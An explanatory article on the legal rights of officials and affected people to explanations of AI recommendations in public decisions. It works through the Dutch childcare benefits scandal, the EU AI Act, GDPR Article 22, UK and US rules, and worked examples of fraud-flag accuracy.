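# Explanation and challenge rights for AI recommendations used by public officials

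## How officials come to decide with AI recommendations

Public officials in many countries now see the output of an AI system before they decide about benefits, bail, visas or the safety of a child. The output may be a score, a flag, a place in a ranking, a summary of the file or a proposed outcome. It is a recommendation if a person considers it before deciding. Explanation and challenge rights concern what the official can find out about the recommendation, how the official can dispute it, and what the person whose money or liberty is at stake can ask the authority to explain.

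### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state refunds part of what parents pay for childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the final entitlement afterwards, so a mistake in an application can leave a family owing thousands of euros. In 2013 the tax authority, which then ran the scheme, introduced a "risk classification model" that picked out the applications most likely to contain errors, and its staff checked those by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that these staff got no information about why an application had received a high risk score. This claim comes from an inquiry by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, which established in July 2020 that the employee could not see which indicators lay behind a score. The tax authority had told the regulator in writing that "the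 handling employee does not know why the system selects a case."

One indicator was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship, and not holding it raised the score. The tax authority removed the indicator from the model in October 2018 because it had stopped predicting errors. A caseworker who could see the indicator might have objected to it years earlier.

Tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations of fraud, some over a missing signature. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the state promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the responsible state secretary told parliament in September 2026 that without faster work the government would miss its target of finishing redress by the end of 2027. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, the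 district court in The Hague held the State liable for harm to the children of one wrongly accused parent. Three members of parliament questioned the government about the judgment the following week in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

The model was only one cause of the harm in the Dutch benefits scandal, and probably not the largest. The Dutch benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen (2024), in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, counted just over 80,000 people whose applications for childcare or rent benefit the model had selected. About 5,500 of them are recognised victims of the scandal. The agency also compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign that staff had treated the model's cases more harshly. The agency was studying itself, though two outside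 professors checked the design and results, and it did not reassess whether individual decisions were right. Much of the damage came from rules unrelated to the model's score. For instance, parents already labelled as fraudsters who owed more than €3,000 were also labelled by default as showing "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred them from repaying in instalments.

The agency's comparison showed one difference. After checking a childcare file that the model had picked, staff marked the applicant for "deviating treatment" in 233 of 600 cases, against 186 of 600 in the comparison group. The guidelines let staff decide when to use this mark, which sent every later application from that person to manual review. The model's selection could therefore affect a family for years, even though the caseworker never saw the reasons for it.

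### Recommendation or automated decision

An automated decision takes effect without anyone's judgment, whereas a recommendation has no effect until a person acts on it. The Dutch system produced both. Each month, software made the waiting draft decisions formal and prepared the payments, except for applications held back for checking. Families with low scores therefore received automated decisions, while applications from families with high scores went to a caseworker along with a recommendation.

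Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two roles a person can have in a decision by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision can be made without the person's contribution, the person is a gate. If the decision goes out unless the person steps in, the person is a switch. A caseworker who must approve a proposed benefit cut is a gate; one who has two days to veto it before the software sends the letter is a switch. An official whose signature is compulsory is a gate, however routinely they sign. The test identifies the person's place in the process, but not how much they think about the decision. One caseworker may read the file and form a view before looking at the score, while another may look at the score first and interpret the file in light of it.

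The answer also depends on which step one looks at. Computer Weekly described a system that the Swedish social insurance agency introduced in 2013, in which a high enough score automatically triggered an investigation. Investigators then had to work out whether anything was wrong with the benefit. Being investigated is itself a burden, so it matters that no person decided whether to open the investigation. The law has its own tests for how much human involvement is enough. Baum and Laux note that the EU's Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

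### Where officials meet recommendations

Agencies usually use these systems because they have too many cases to check by hand. Dienst Toeslagen permanently shut down its old model in 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law, but the agency still says it cannot check every application by hand and must select which ones to check. By the end of 2024 it was running a second pilot of a new selection model for rent benefit. The Dutch tax authority has also kept automated selection, and in August 2025 the data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urged it to draw up a plan for testing its tools against the law (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025).

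Detecting benefit fraud is probably the most familiar use of AI recommendations. Amnesty International found that Danish authorities use an algorithm called Really Single, which predicts a person's family or relationship status, to find fraud in pension and childcare schemes. Scottish Legal News reported in *Denmark* that the algorithm is one of up to 60 models meant to detect fraud and flag people for officials to investigate further.

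In bail decisions, the recommendation concerns a defendant's future behaviour. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American criminal justice, uses questions about criminal history, behaviour and personal circumstances to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend or miss a court date. Judges often use its scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, according to Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review from the French data protection authority. A judge cannot check this forecast against the file the way a caseworker can check a childcare contract, because the event has not happened yet.

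Immigration authorities have used similar tools to assess applicants. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) describes a British Home Office tool for visa applications that treated nationality as a risk factor. The Home Office suspended it after accusations of "entrenched racism". In child protection, a social worker deciding whether to send someone to a home may see a score alongside the report of suspected neglect. Police officers may get a list of places or people to watch, or a possible match for a face. Language models now also produce summaries and draft decisions, which contain no score and can shape a case through what they leave out.

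### Who explains what to whom

Four parties appear in all of these settings. The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI systems, defines the first two, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the public sector, the deployer is normally the benefits agency, police force or court administration as a whole. The official is the individual caseworker, officer or judge who receives the recommendation and decides. The affected person is the one the decision is about.

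A single body can be both provider and deployer, as the Dutch tax authority would be today because its own programmers worked on its model. Where the roles are separate, knowledge of the model tends to stay with the supplier. The campaign group Big Brother Watch describes a British fraud-risk model from the firm Xantura that uses factors such as age, number of children and the profile of a postcode. The supplier decides the weight of each factor and keeps it secret, and the claimant never learns the score. An official who uses such a score can pass on only what the supplier has disclosed to the authority.

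The official therefore needs to know why the system gave its output in a particular case, and the affected person needs to know why the authority made its decision. Levitina points out that gaps in the first explanation carry over into the second, because an authority can give people meaningful information about a system only if it has that information, and its human reviewers may be unable to access or understand it.

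The Dutch case fits this only in part. Parents mostly wanted to know which document was missing or which detail was wrong. A caseworker could have told them from the file without knowing anything about the score, but Amnesty International reports that the tax authority consistently refused to clarify its decisions. Even a perfect explanation of the score to caseworkers would not have helped those parents. Telling parents the score would not have helped them much either, because a high score explains why someone opened the file but does not justify cutting a benefit.

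### How past cases become a score

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens described step by step how the Dutch model worked. The tax authority started with old applications that it had sorted into correct and incorrect. A training program compared the two groups on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre, and identified which were associated with errors. This produced a scorecard that assigned points to each indicator. Every month the software added up the points for all new applications and changes and ranked them on a scale from 0 to 1. Only an application that scored points on several indicators received a high score. In principle, staff checked everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that.

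As an invented example, suppose that 3 in 100 past claims were irregular overall, but 9 in 100 were irregular among people who had moved house twice in a year. A program trained on those claims will add points for moving house, without anyone deciding that movers are suspicious. It will do so whatever the reason movers make more mistakes (perhaps letters go to the old address). When a new claimant who has moved twice gets a high score, the score reflects a resemblance to earlier claims and is not evidence of what this claimant did. A score of 0.8 also doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of an error. If the scores were designed to rank applications, someone has to check separately how often applications with that score turn out to be wrong.

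The Dutch model's scores depended on earlier human judgments, because an application counted as "incorrect" in the training data if someone had judged it so. Staff lowered or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the applications the model selected, but that rate may overstate its accuracy, since the government conceded in 2021 that staff had, with hindsight, applied the rules too strictly. Dienst Toeslagen also examined 600 of the selected childcare files, chosen to cover different outcomes, and found that 67 of the applicants had lodged an objection or asked for a revision; 46 of them succeeded. The tax authority kept training the model on new examples of correct and incorrect applications. If these included over-strict corrections, the model was learning the office's severity along with the applicants' mistakes, and a caseworker who took a high score as independent confirmation was partly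 relying on colleagues' earlier judgments.

### One flagged file

A hypothetical benefits office has 10,000 claims, of which 300 contain an irregularity. A model flags 600 claims for an official to check. Of those, 180 are irregular and 420 are not.

| | Irregular | In order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 9,280 | 9,400 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

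Of the model's 600 flags, 180 (30%) are correct, and it finds 180 of the 300 irregular claims (60%). A provider could also truthfully say that the model sorts 9,460 of the 10,000 claims correctly (94.6%). That figure is nearly useless here, since a model that never flagged anybody would score 97%.

The model is still useful, because 30 of every 100 flagged files contain an irregularity, compared with 3 of every 100 files picked at random. The office could lower the threshold to catch some of the 120 irregular claims the model misses, but it would also flag more claims wrongly and spend more hours checking. More training data can't settle where to set the threshold, because that is a choice about staff time and how many innocent people the office is willing to bother.

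An official who receives one of the 600 files and has been told the figures knows that about 3 in 10 files like it contain an irregularity, so the claim is more likely than not in order. That 30% is an average over the whole batch. Files near the top of the ranking may well contain irregularities more often than files near the bottom, but the official does not know where this claim ranks. The flag also does not show which features raised the score, whether the data behind them are correct, or whether any irregularity is a slip or a fraud. An official who has not been told the figures knows only that the system flagged the file as suspect, and "high risk" on a screen can easily suggest a probability well above 30%.

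Experience may not correct this impression. The official never sees the 120 irregular claims that the model missed, and learns from a wrong flag only by checking the claim thoroughly enough to find that nothing was wrong with it.

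## When a recommendation falls under the rules

The official with the flagged file would judge it better if somebody had passed on the 30% figure. Whether anyone has to do so depends first on whether the law covers the system. The tests for this differ, so the same flag can fall under one set of rules but not another. Under the EU's AI Act, coverage depends on what the provider built the system to do. Under data protection law, it depends on how much a person contributed to the decision, and under US federal policy, on how much the decision relies on the system's output.

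### The uses on the AI Act's list

The AI Act attaches its strictest duties to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, but in public offices the usual reason is Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. These entries matter most to officials:

| Area in Annex III | What the system is for |
|---|---|
| Biometrics (point 1) | Identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits, recognising emotions |
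| Education (point 3) | Deciding admissions, marking work, choosing a level of education for someone, detecting cheating |
| Public benefits and services (point 5) | Judging whether someone qualifies for an essential benefit or service; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming it; ranking emergency calls |
| Law enforcement (point 6) | Assessing whether someone may become a victim, offend or reoffend; lie detection; weighing the reliability of evidence; profiling people in criminal investigations |
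| Migration, asylum and borders (point 7) | Lie detection; assessing the risk a person poses; helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications; detecting or identifying people |
| Courts (point 8) | Helping judges to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law to a case |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the fullest account of what these entries cover. Under the draft, a police tool that ranks individuals by their risk of offending is on the list, but one that maps risky streets from purely geographical data is not. Judges in criminal cases count as law enforcement authorities for this purpose, which would bring a bail score like COMPAS under point 6. Tax and customs authorities doing ordinary administrative work do not count. A model that picks tax returns for a routine audit may therefore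 fall outside the list, while the same technique applied to childcare benefit is on it.

The draft has no separate entry for child protection. It includes childcare and social assistance among the essential services in point 5, but describes these as things people apply for or receive. A parent whom a neighbour has reported for neglect has not applied for a service, so a score for that report fits the wording poorly, if at all.

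The Act also covers only AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce an output. The Dutch risk model would very likely qualify because it learned from old applications. The rule that labelled some parents with debts above €3,000 as showing intent or gross negligence probably would not, because people wrote it and the tax authority applied it. Rules like this did much of the damage in the benefits scandal, and the high-risk duties would not have applied to them.

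### Why human review does not change the classification

In the European Commission's view, a benefits agency's fraud model can be high-risk even if a caseworker makes every decision. Classification depends on the purpose the provider gave the system, and having a person act on the output does not change that purpose. Human oversight is also a duty that high-risk status imposes. If having an overseer removed the status, an agency could avoid the duty to organise oversight properly by appointing someone to approve outputs without checking them.

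In an example from the draft that is very close to the flagged file, a system checks applications for sickness benefit for irregularities or signs of fraud, and a case handler takes over any application it flags. The system is high-risk because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular applicant is high-risk too, even though the case handler remains responsible for the decision.

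A provider's advertising counts as evidence of a system's purpose, as do its instructions for use. According to the European Commission, a provider that promotes a general chatbot for every kind of office work cannot avoid the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. An authority can also take on a provider's duties by changing a system's purpose, for instance if it starts assessing benefit claims with a general chatbot that was not previously high-risk.

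### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk category if the system does a minor job that does not materially influence the decision. Any one of four conditions is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting scanned visa files into text and marking exact duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, without changing the outcome.
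- It detects departures from earlier decision patterns once the human assessment is complete, and nobody changes that assessment without a proper review.
- It prepares for the assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions and internal guidelines that apply.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Scoring the documents in a visa file, or labelling them "useful" or "less useful", goes beyond a procedural task. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case cannot count as preparatory. Very few scores, flags and proposed outcomes can therefore qualify for the exemption, so it matters mainly for summaries, translations and search tools.

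A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, economic situation or likely behaviour. A customs model that assesses a consignment from its route and container number does not profile anybody. The Dutch model profiled people because it used details such as citizenship to estimate whether a family's application contained errors. Its provider could not have claimed the exemption even if it had proved that caseworkers disregarded half the model's flags.

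The draft is less firm about summaries. In one example, a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler deciding on healthcare benefits is exempt because it only condenses the reports and the case handler must review the relevant information in them before deciding. A tool that summarises an interview is exempt on similar grounds if the case handler took part in the conversation and can check the text. The Commission says that review can help to show that a task is minor, but that a provider cannot simply add a review requirement and call the system low-risk. That distinction will probably be hard to enforce, since agencies buy summary tools largely to save their staff reading.

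An exempt tool loses its exemption if it becomes part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences decisions. An example is a summariser that feeds a fraud score.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It has to document its reasons before launch and register the system in an EU database, where an authority thinking of buying the tool can look it up. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to get around the rules. Until one of them reclassifies it, the provider's decision exempts the deployer as well as the provider from the high-risk duties.

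### When the duties start

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. According to its recitals, technical standards were late and national supervisory and certification arrangements were slow to be set up. The amended text of the European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets the start date for Annex III systems at 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. Article 86, which gives affected persons a right to an explanation, formally kept its start date of 2 August 2026, but it depends on the postponed classification.

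Most of the standards are still unpublished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note since updated by its author, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

Systems already in use have longer to comply. Under Article 111(2), an existing high-risk system comes under the Act only when its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, takes account of the July amendment and keeps that date. The EU's own large databases, including those for visas and borders, have until the end of 2030. An agency with an old fraud model therefore has a reason to leave its design unchanged for a few years.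 Article 111(2) does not specify whether retraining a model on new cases, as the Dutch tax authority did, counts as a significant change.

The Commission's guidelines are also unfinished. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and the legal deadline for the final text is August 2027, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Secure Privacy, a compliance firm, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but it had not appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

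### When a score is itself the decision

Data protection law already applies to these systems. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public authorities will usually need the last exception. Police work on criminal offences comes under a separate directive with a similar rule.

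On a plain reading, an authority can avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker make the final decision. The Court of Justice made that harder in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a woman was to meet her payment obligations and sent the figure to a bank, which refused her a loan. When she asked how it had reached the figure, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision.

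The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The referring German court had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges worried that if only the bank's final decision counted, there would be a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not have to. The same problem arises when a council buys a fraud score from a supplier that keeps its weights secret.

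*SCHUFA* concerned a private contract, and the Court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". Its broad reading of "decision" should carry over to public offices, but proving reliance there would be difficult. If caseworkers agree with a score nine times out of ten, they may be deferring to it, or the score may be right that often. To tell which, an authority would need to know what its staff would have decided without the score.

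### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK has moved the other way. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

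If a significant decision fails the test, Article 22C requires the authority to inform the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and let them obtain human intervention. Article 22B restricts such decisions more tightly where they use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Article 22D allows ministers to specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. Outside the restricted cases, British law now broadly permits fully automated decisions with these safeguards, whereas the EU starts from a prohibition.

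Human involvement cannot remove a system from the AI Act's high-risk list, but under Article 22C the safeguards do not apply if that involvement is meaningful. The affected person will find it hard to argue that it was not meaningful, because they rarely know how long the official spent on the file or what was on the screen. *SCHUFA* might have helped them, but it was decided after 2020, so British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it.

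### "High-impact AI" in US federal agencies

For US federal agencies, the threshold comes from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must then test the system before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it and arrange human oversight. It must also give affected people a way to appeal and take feedback from the public. The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these minimum practices. The memo does not bind the states, whose caseworkers run much of the American benefits system.

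The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has decided that several of its tools fall below the threshold because staff do not rely fully on the output, although the memo presumes such uses to be high-impact. Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls this a loophole in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026). Froude argues that people cannot review an output independently once they have seen it, because it continues to influence what they do.

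This argument goes too far as a reading of the memo. Every piece of information influences the person who reads it, so if influence were enough, "principal basis" would exclude almost nothing. Froude's example of the surveillance towers on the border is more convincing. The towers' software detects objects, estimates whether one is likely to be a person and alerts border agents. DHS says that the AI "merely alerts" staff to something it was trained to detect. But the agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts largely determine where they go. The decision to send an agent therefore rests on the alert, even though the agent's later decision about whether to make an arrest may well rest mainly on what they find there.

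Annex III of the AI Act, by contrast, lists systems for detecting people in border control. A comparable European tower would therefore start out on the list, and the presence of a border guard would not remove it.

### The benefits flag under each test

In the hypothetical benefits office described earlier, the model flagged 600 of 10,000 claims, 420 of them wrongly. The model is high-risk under the Commission's draft, and the profiling rule prevents any exemption. The results of the other tests depend on which decision is examined.

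Suppose the officials check all 600 files properly, clear the 420 claimants whose claims are in order and cut the benefits of the other 180. They reject the flag in 70% of cases, so they are not drawing strongly on it when they cut a benefit, and Article 22 would probably not apply to the cuts. The British safeguards would not apply either, because the human involvement is meaningful. In a US federal agency, the flag would hardly be the principal basis for the cut.

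The choice of whom to investigate looks different, because no person made it and the flag was its only basis. A claimant could argue that the investigation is itself a significant decision, especially if the office withholds payment in the meantime. If somebody only reads the file a second time, the effect may be too slight for Article 22 or its British replacement to apply. The Commission's draft avoids this difficulty by treating selection for scrutiny as enough for high-risk status.

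The Dutch figures show how hard the reliance test would be to apply. Caseworkers lowered or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of selected applications, which is well short of "almost every time", but the percentage alone cannot show how much they relied on the flag.

### The summaries of barring referrals

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Almost 110,000 people are on them, and a barred person who seeks such work breaks the law. Employers and others refer people to the service, and caseworkers decide whom to bar. In October 2026 the DBS published a transparency record about a tool that summarises these referrals. British government bodies must produce such records for many of the algorithms they use. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record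 at length.

The tool summarises key information from the evidence and cites the source document for each point. The summary appears when a caseworker first opens a referral submitted through the online portal. About 16 caseworkers use it for triage, the first look at a case, and receive some 1,200 cases a month. According to the record, they "still review the evidence and make all decisions as before". The DBS tested the tool on fabricated data, 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then roughly 140 real cases.

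The AI Act does not apply to the DBS, but the tool would be hard to classify under it. Barring someone from an occupation is neither a benefits decision nor recruitment, and it is not obviously law enforcement, so Annex III might not cover the tool. If it did, the provider would compare the tool to the exempt summaries of medical reports, since the DBS also requires its caseworkers to review the source material. An opponent could reply that picking out the "key information" about an allegation means judging what is useful, which the Commission does not accept as a narrow procedural task.

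The test under Article 22A is whether the caseworkers' involvement is meaningful. Each caseworker averages about 75 referrals a month, or three to four per working day. If they do nothing else, they have around two hours for each referral, which is enough to read many files properly, though perhaps not the longest. On these figures their involvement looks meaningful, in which case the Article 22C safeguards would not apply. A person the DBS intends to bar still gets eight weeks to respond under the barring procedure itself.

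Illingworth worries most about what a summary leaves out. The DBS automatically checks whether each statement in a summary follows from the passages the tool retrieved. A summary can pass these checks and still omit a page the tool never retrieved, and a caseworker who sees nothing alarming may close the case. Illingworth does not report an instance of this, and the DBS has published no accuracy figure that would show how often it happens. The DBS lists over-reliance among the tool's risks and responds with training, guidance, mandatory review of the sources, management oversight and quality checks.

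Data protection law is poorly suited to catching such an omission. It protects the person whose data the authority processes, and someone referred to the DBS has no reason to complain if it wrongly closes their case. The harm would fall on the children or adults they go on to work with. The duty in UK administrative law to make reasonable inquiries before deciding fits this problem better, because it applies however much of the work a human did.

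## What the AI Act requires a system to tell the official

From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk fraud model will have to tell the benefits office how to interpret its flags. Article 13 of the AI Act lists what the provider must tell the office, and Article 14 describes what the people who oversee the system must be able to do. Neither article requires the provider to inform the caseworker directly, so what the caseworker learns depends largely on what the office passes on.

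### What the provider tells the authority

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 13* starts with a general rule that a high-risk system must be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The rule sets no fixed minimum, but the type and degree of transparency must let the provider and the deployer meet their other duties. An authority that has to organise human oversight can therefore expect whatever transparency its overseers need.

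The provider must also supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. But the deployer is the whole authority, so instructions that its data scientists understand may satisfy the wording even if no caseworker can follow them. The AAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, advises providers to consider the deployer's technical knowledge before drafting. For a benefits agency, that probably means a separate short version for caseworkers.

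Article 13(3) lists the minimum contents. Several items carry a qualifier, and the items without one leave questions open too.

| What the instructions cover | Qualifier | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | None | Little |
| Level of accuracy and its metrics | None | Which metric to report |
| Circumstances that may affect the accuracy | "known and foreseeable" | How much testing outside the original setting the provider must do |
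| Circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | "known or foreseeable" | How hard the provider must look for them |
| The system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output | "where applicable" | Whether the provider must build such capabilities or only describe existing ones |
| Performance for specific persons or groups | "when appropriate" | Which groups, and whether a lack of data is an excuse |
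| Input data, and relevant facts about training and test data | "when appropriate" | Whether the official learns who labelled the past cases |
| Information for interpreting the output | "where applicable" | When an output needs no interpretation |
| Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | None | Whether any such aids must exist |
| How to collect, store and interpret the logs | "where relevant" | Whether the official ever sees them |

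The phrase "where applicable" matters most to a caseworker when it qualifies the item on explaining output. A narrow reading lets a provider that built no explanation feature leave the item blank, while a broader reading excuses only systems whose output nobody would need explained.

The same words are odder when they qualify the information for interpreting the output, because the general rule requires without qualification that deployers be able to interpret the output. The two provisions are consistent if the provider may put that information somewhere else, such as on the screen next to the score. A provider that gives no such information anywhere for a score that needs it would breach the general rule.

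The qualifier "when appropriate" could have mattered in the Netherlands. The tax authority's model raised the scores of applicants without Dutch citizenship, and separate accuracy figures for citizens and non-citizens might have shown whether that was justified. A provider would find it hard to defend leaving out those figures when its model uses citizenship as an indicator. It could more easily defend leaving out figures for a characteristic it has no data on, such as ethnicity, though those figures may be the most useful.

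The instructions must always state the level of accuracy and its metrics, but these may not be enough for a caseworker to interpret a flag. In the hypothetical benefits office, the model sorted 94.6% of claims correctly, but only 30% of its flags were right. A provider that reported only the 94.6% would have stated a level of accuracy and a metric, but would probably still break the general rule, because nobody can interpret a flag from that number.

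Even the 30% figure would not hold in every office. Suppose a second office buys the same model, but only 1 in 100 of its claims is irregular instead of 3 in 100. If the model still finds 60% of the irregular claims and wrongly flags the same share of the others, 10,000 claims produce 60 correct flags and about 429 wrong ones, so only 12% of the flags are right. The provider has to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy, and a different rate of irregularities is surely one of them.

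Another difficulty is that providers of tools built on language models may not know enough about them. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for providers of recruitment tools. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they argue that a provider that builds on another company's model may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show compliance, although it remains responsible for the finished system. The deployer then struggles to oversee the tool. An agency that buys a summariser for case files could be in the same position.

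### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14(4) is about people. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation so that they can detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
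- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the authority to carry out. For example, it could show a reliability figure beside each flag, or write in the instructions that the authority should teach its staff that figure. The second option costs the provider less, but a busy office is more likely to forget it.

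Point (a) requires less understanding than the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 did. *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, an analysis of that proposal, quotes it as requiring overseers to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of a system. The final text changes this to "properly understand the relevant" capacities and limitations, which is more realistic, since few engineers fully understand a large model. A benefits caseworker needs to know that the model ranks claims by their resemblance to past irregular ones, that it misses 40% of irregular claims and that it cannot distinguish mistakes from fraud. How its weights were set is probably not "relevant" in this sense.

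The monitoring half of point (a) is harder for an individual official, who sees too few cases. If 30% of the model's flags are right, a caseworker who checks ten flagged files should find about three irregular claims. If the model deteriorated until only 15% were right, the caseworker would expect one or two. But even at 30%, about one in seven batches of ten contains no more than one irregular claim, so one poor batch is weak evidence that the model has deteriorated. Somebody has to pool the whole office's results and show them to the people who are supposed to notice the problem.

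Point (c) assumes that an output has a correct interpretation. For instance, a score of 0.8 that only ranks claims does not mean an 80% chance of fraud. To interpret a summary correctly, the official needs to know what the tool was looking for and which documents it searched. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) also reads Article 14 as requiring the person operating the system to understand the relevance of the input. That makes sense in a benefits office, where a flag may be based on an address the claimant left months ago.

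### Whether officials have a right of their own

Articles 13 and 14 give officials no personal right to an explanation, so a caseworker cannot use them to demand the reasons for a flag from the provider or the employer. The provider owes transparency to deployers under Article 13, and even under Article 14 it supplies the system "to the deployer". Article 86 does create a right to an explanation, but gives it to the affected person.

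Article 14(4) still gives the official something close to a right to an explanation. If the people who oversee a system cannot interpret its output correctly, the provider has not met the requirement, even if the authority's IT department understands the model well. A caseworker's confusion is then evidence of a breach. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including a caseworker, can complain to a market surveillance authority. A complaint may lead to an investigation of the system, but the caseworker won't learn from it why the model selected a particular file.

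The Act also leaves a gap in who counts as an overseer. The abilities in Article 14(4) belong to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned", and the authority makes that assignment under Article 26(2). An authority could choose a supervisor or a small technical team and leave out the caseworkers who receive the flags. Point (d) doesn't clearly forbid this, but it counts against it, because an overseer must be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation", and a supervisor who never opens the files can hardly do that.

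An authority that builds its own model, as the Dutch tax authority did, has the duties of both provider and deployer. The Dutch staff who did not know why the system selected a case would have had a good argument under point (c), but they would have had to make it to their own employer or complain about that employer to a regulator.

### Reasons for each case, or good documentation

Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether the Act requires reasons for individual outputs. They distinguish a global explanation, which describes how a model works in general, from a local one, which gives the reasons for one output. For example, saying that the fraud model uses address history is a global explanation, while saying that two recent moves raised this claimant's score is a local one.

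*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) finds that the 2021 proposal required global explanations in great detail but addressed local ones only indirectly. The final text still supports that reading in several places. The instructions for use are written before any claimant applies, so they cannot contain the reasons for a particular flag. The item on explaining output applies only "where applicable". Point (c) mentions interpretation tools as an example and refers to those "available", so it does not seem to require new ones. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds that the Act never explicitly mentions explainable AI, the field that develops such tools, and that it uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" without clearly distinguishing them.

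The opposing argument starts from the same phrase, "interpretation tools and methods", which *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) reads as a direct reference to explainable AI. The general rule requires that deployers be able to interpret "a system's output", and officials receive outputs one at a time. The power to disregard a flag in a particular situation is also of little use to an official who knows nothing about what produced it. The final Act adds two items that the 2021 proposal lacked, one on explaining output and one on interpreting it, which weakens the older argument that the text does not cover local explanations.

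Some compliance checks already adopt the second reading. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) tests Article 13 partly by checking whether a system gives understandable local explanations of its outputs. This test is a proposal for auditors and has no legal force.

Article 86 seems to support the second reading, since an authority that must explain the AI system's role in a decision needs information to do so. But the wording of Article 13 weakens this argument, because it ties the degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter, among the remedies.

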